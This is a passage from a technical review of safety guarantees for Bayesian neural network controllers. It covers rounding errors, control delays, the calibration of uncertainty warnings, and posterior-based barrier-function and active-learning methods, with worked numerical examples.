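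The method could also work for a BNN controller, because it needs only a range of possible actions in each state when the controller is complex. Bounds on the outputs of all networks in a weight box could provide that range. However, the grid limits the method to systems with a few state variables, and Lin and colleagues guarantee safety only for a fixed time.

The barrier certificate of Zeng and colleagues covers every action in the band p(x) ± γ for unlimited time, whatever causes the deviation from p, so the band can absorb some sensor error. If p changes by at most L_p per unit of state, a sensor error of size e uses up to L_p·e of the margin γ. With L_p = 1 and a margin of 0.1, as in three of their systems, a sensor error of 0.1 could use the whole margin and leave none for the variation caused by random weights.

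### When the processor rounds numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a computed sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network computed in exact arithmetic and still give wrong bounds for the network that runs on the hardware.

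These errors are usually tiny in a controller with 16 hidden units, but even a tiny error can make the system unsafe if the proof leaves no margin. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that drives towards a wall and cannot reverse. In each control cycle, it may choose any speed too low to reach the wall before the cycle ends. In exact arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But if it always moves 1 millimetre per second faster than intended and tries to stop a metre from the wall, it will hit the wall about 17 minutes later. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot reverse to correct the error.

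Teuber, Lohar and Beckert treat this as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent changes it by up to a fixed amount. A control envelope is robust if the controller always has an action that keeps the system safe, whatever the opponent does. The cruise-control envelope from the earlier VerSAILLE work was not robust when the car could choose any acceleration within a continuous range, so they modified it.

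They then verify the network with the perturbation included and use the tool Daisy to choose how many digits each calculation needs to keep the rounding error within the allowed amount. The resulting guarantee holds for unlimited time, and the same approach can allow for bounded errors in sensing and actuation.

A proof for a weight box already covers rounded weights that are still in the box. A rounding error in a unit's input has the same effect as a small change in that unit's offset. If all the offsets are random, the controller can draw them from slightly narrower intervals than the proof allows, leaving room for the largest possible rounding error. The proof then covers these errors too.

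The controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* avoid the problem. Unlike conventional neural networks, they can run directly as Boolean circuits, without floating-point multiplication, and their inputs and outputs take only a limited number of values. A verifier can therefore check exactly what the hardware computes.

### When actions arrive late

Lechner and colleagues assume that the controller acts at fixed intervals, and Zeng and colleagues assume that it reacts instantly. A delay can make a good controller unsafe. In the scalar system, a weight of 1.2 normally shrinks the state by 70% per step. But if each action uses the measurement from the step before, and the last two measurements were both 0.9, the next three states are 0.27, −0.675 and −1.34, so the system fails at the third step.

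One remedy is to include the previous measurement in the state and prove safety whether the controller uses the old or the new one. This doubles the number of state variables. Proofs like those of Teuber, Lohar and Beckert instead specify a control cycle of at most T seconds, so they also cover any shorter cycle. The band of Zeng and colleagues can also tolerate a short delay, because a delay has the same effect as a sensor error. If the state moves at up to 2 units per second and L_p is 1, a delay of 0.05 seconds uses up a margin of 0.1.

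Rejection sampling can itself cause delays because the number of draws it needs varies. For a weight box with a posterior mass of 0.45, one step in 400 needs more than ten draws. At 20 steps per second, this happens about every 20 seconds. Drawing each weight directly from its truncated distribution avoids the variation.

### The case for uncertainty as a warning

No proof covers every fault, so it would help if the controller could recognise an unfamiliar situation and switch to something safer. This is the main safety argument for BNNs, and Zhou and colleagues still list safety among the benefits of Bayesian methods.

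*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposes using model uncertainty to measure how far a self-driving car's situation is from its training data, and passing that uncertainty through every stage of the software. In a hypothetical example, a car approaches an intersection and detects an oncoming vehicle, but misses its indicator. An ordinary network passes on only its best guess, that the vehicle will go straight. A Bayesian network also passes on the chance that it will turn, so the car can slow down. The paper acknowledges that approximate posteriors can understate uncertainty.

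Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) used uncertainty to choose between neural network controllers on a one-fifth-scale car driving around an oval track (*Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*). Three BNNs learned to imitate a model predictive controller, one from GPS data and the other two from the left and right cameras. Twenty times per second, the system used dropout to take ten samples from each network, then applied the mean steering action of the network with the lowest variance. They chose one network instead of averaging all three to avoid mixing left and right turns.

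They then added artificial faults, making the GPS position jump off the track and drawing grey bars across the camera images. Each network on its own crashed in all ten tests. The combined system completed 51 laps without a crash, and the share of actions from each network shifted away from the faulty sensors:

| Fault | GPS network | Left camera network | Right camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
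| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

This is good evidence that variance can reveal gross sensor faults. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the table shows faults in only 18 of the 51 laps. Eighteen laps without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 15% per lap, at 95% confidence. At least one sensor was also working at all times, and a simple check could have flagged a GPS position outside the track. The GPS fault raised the variance by orders of magnitude, but the left camera fault only doubled it, so a subtler fault might have gone unnoticed.

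Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, used a network's uncertainty to decide when to ignore it. In their simulation, a physics-based model flies a quadcopter and a network corrects the model for effects such as drag. The system drops the correction if the network's uncertainty exceeds five times its average on test data. This uncertainty combines known sensor noise with the disagreement between networks sampled by dropout. According to the paper, methods that sample networks without modelling the noise are overconfident.

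On a figure-eight course, the average tracking error was 0.299 without the network, 0.255 with it, and 0.234 when an uncertainty check could drop the network's corrections. On a circular course, the figures were 0.271, 0.086 and 0.084, so most of the improvement there came from the network and the uncertainty check added little. The experiment measured accuracy, not safety, but its design is sensible because the system falls back on a simple model that engineers understand well.

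The experiment described earlier, in which a simulated car braked when its sampled networks disagreed, also provides some evidence about collisions. All three experiments took place in simulation or on a small test vehicle.

### Why the warning may not come

A warning is reliable only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that events with a stated probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied calibration in networks simple enough for the Bayesian prediction to be computed exactly. They limited the inner layers to 200,000 random settings and gave the last layer's weights a Gaussian prior. The prediction is a weighted average of Gaussian distributions, one for each setting of the inner layers.

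For many network sizes, several settings fitted the training data about equally well but gave different predictions for a new input. An approximation built around one setting misses this disagreement and is too confident. Variational inference is prone to this error because it tends to settle around a single peak.

An exact posterior would not necessarily solve the problem. When Fisher and Marzouk constructed settings that all fitted the data equally well, the predictions did not become more certain as the network and the data set grew in proportion. They concluded that even the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated. But their new inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they did not directly test unfamiliar situations, where a warning matters most.

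The two-unit pendulum network shows how a warning can fail there. Suppose only the weights from the hidden units to the action are random. If the rod leans at θ = 0.4 and swings back at v = −1.6, both hidden units output zero, because 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0. The action is zero for every draw of the weights, so the BNN appears completely certain even if the training data contained no similar state. The spread of actions in such a network depends on the size of its hidden units' outputs, which need not increase with distance from the data.

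The way the BNN was trained can also make its uncertainty uninformative. Lechner and colleagues probably fixed the spread of their networks' weights in advance. If so, that spread cannot show where data were scarce.

Even if the controller's uncertainty were perfectly calibrated, it would miss many of the faults described above. A sensor that reads 0.05 too low still gives plausible readings, and a late action need not give the network unusual inputs. If the plant's growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the state may stay in a familiar range until just before failure. For a plant with few state variables, comparing each measured state with the model's prediction is often a better check. With a growth factor of 1.6, the next state from x = 0.9 is 0.09 higher than the model predicts, and a good sensor can detect that difference without a BNN.

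### The proof does not use the uncertainty

In both safe-weight-set methods, the posterior helps determine where to place the weight boxes and how much probability they contain, but the proof treats every weight in the set alike. If the weights were drawn uniformly from the set, the system would still be surely safe, but the spread of actions would no longer reflect the training data. The proof and the uncertainty warning therefore need separate evidence.

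The proof and the warning can work together if actions are drawn from the safe weight set and warnings are computed from the full posterior. The controller would also need a fallback that is safe from any state where the warning might occur. If the fallback's actions stay within Zeng and colleagues' band, or keep the state in Lechner and colleagues' invariant, the existing proof covers the switch. Emergency braking would usually need its own proof, since switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe. Lee and colleagues leave safe switching between their networks to future work.

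### Why not just use the mean?

To give a warning, the controller can compute its uncertainty from many draws and still apply the mean action, much as Lee and colleagues do. So what does it gain by applying the action from a single draw instead?

The best reason to use a Bayesian controller is exploration. If the plant model is right, drawing the weights from a safe set makes this exploration safe while the controller is still learning. Sampling also avoids averaging incompatible actions, such as swerving left and swerving right. Zeng and colleagues expect the redundancy of many networks to make control more robust.

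For a finished controller, the case for using the mean weights is stronger. Ordinary verification tools apply to the mean network, and they can handle larger networks. Random actions also usually make control less precise. In the scalar system, the average squared state after one step is 25% larger with an unrestricted random weight than with the mean weight. The controller doesn't need random weights to choose between two equally good actions. It can choose the more probable one, or always go left if they are equally probable.

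The mean therefore seems the better default once learning has stopped, unless it combines incompatible actions. A safe weight set is still useful when the mean is used, because it covers the mean network if it contains the mean weights, and it also covers small later updates and the rounding of weights.

### Guarantees that do use the posterior

Some recent methods decide which actions are safe using posterior uncertainty about the plant rather than about the controller's weights.

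*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* uses Bayesian control barrier functions for machines whose stored energy is unknown. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every state, learns the energy from data. For a machine that must not hit a wall, the barrier function is

h(x) = φ(x) − T(x)/κ

where φ is a measure of the room left before the wall, T is the kinetic energy, and κ is a positive constant. The machine is in the safe set if h is at least zero. Since the true T is unknown, the method uses a high estimate, the mean plus several standard deviations.

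Suppose that φ = 1, κ = 10 and the mean estimate of T is 6, and that the method adds three standard deviations to the mean. If the standard deviation is 1, h is 1 − (6 + 3)/10 = 0.1, and the machine is in the safe set. If the standard deviation is 2, h is 1 − (6 + 6)/10 = −0.2, and the machine is outside the safe set. Greater uncertainty thus reduces the region in which the machine may operate.

A safety filter then adjusts the controller's actions to keep h from becoming negative. It also has to allow for uncertainty about how the machine moves without any input. If the energy and motion estimates are each wrong with a probability of at most 1%, the machine is safe with a probability of at least 98%. This figure depends on the estimates being calibrated. The experiments used a simulated mass on a spring.

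*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) relies less on calibration. Its plant model is a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. Only the network's last-layer weights are uncertain, and the system updates them by Bayesian linear regression after each measurement. At each step, a model predictive controller may plan only through states for which the whole uncertainty interval of the output lies within the safety limits.

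The width of this interval is the posterior standard deviation multiplied by a factor β on either side of the mean. The proof does not require the prior to be correct. It requires a known bound C on the error of the initial guess, and β grows with both C and the amount learned:

β = √(2 ln(R/δ)) + √(C/σ²)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, σ is a bound on the scale of the measurement noise, and R measures how much the data have narrowed the posterior. With one uncertain weight, R is 10 if the weight's standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. If δ is 0.01 and the initial guess was within one standard deviation of the truth, so that C = σ², then β is about 4.7. An ordinary 99% Gaussian interval would extend only 2.6 standard deviations, but the wider interval holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least 99%.

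The controller stops exploring once it has learned enough to control the plant almost as well as it could with the true model. In a simulated district heating system, it stayed within the safety limits, and its costs were close to those of a controller given the true model. The guarantee assumes that the pre-trained inner layers describe the plant's dynamics exactly, so a fault that changes those dynamics would invalidate it.

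Either approach could in principle be combined with a BNN controller. The safety filter, for example, could adjust actions drawn from the controller's full posterior, with no need to discard any weights. The system would then be safe with high probability instead of certainly safe, but the guarantee would account for what the engineer does not know about the plant.
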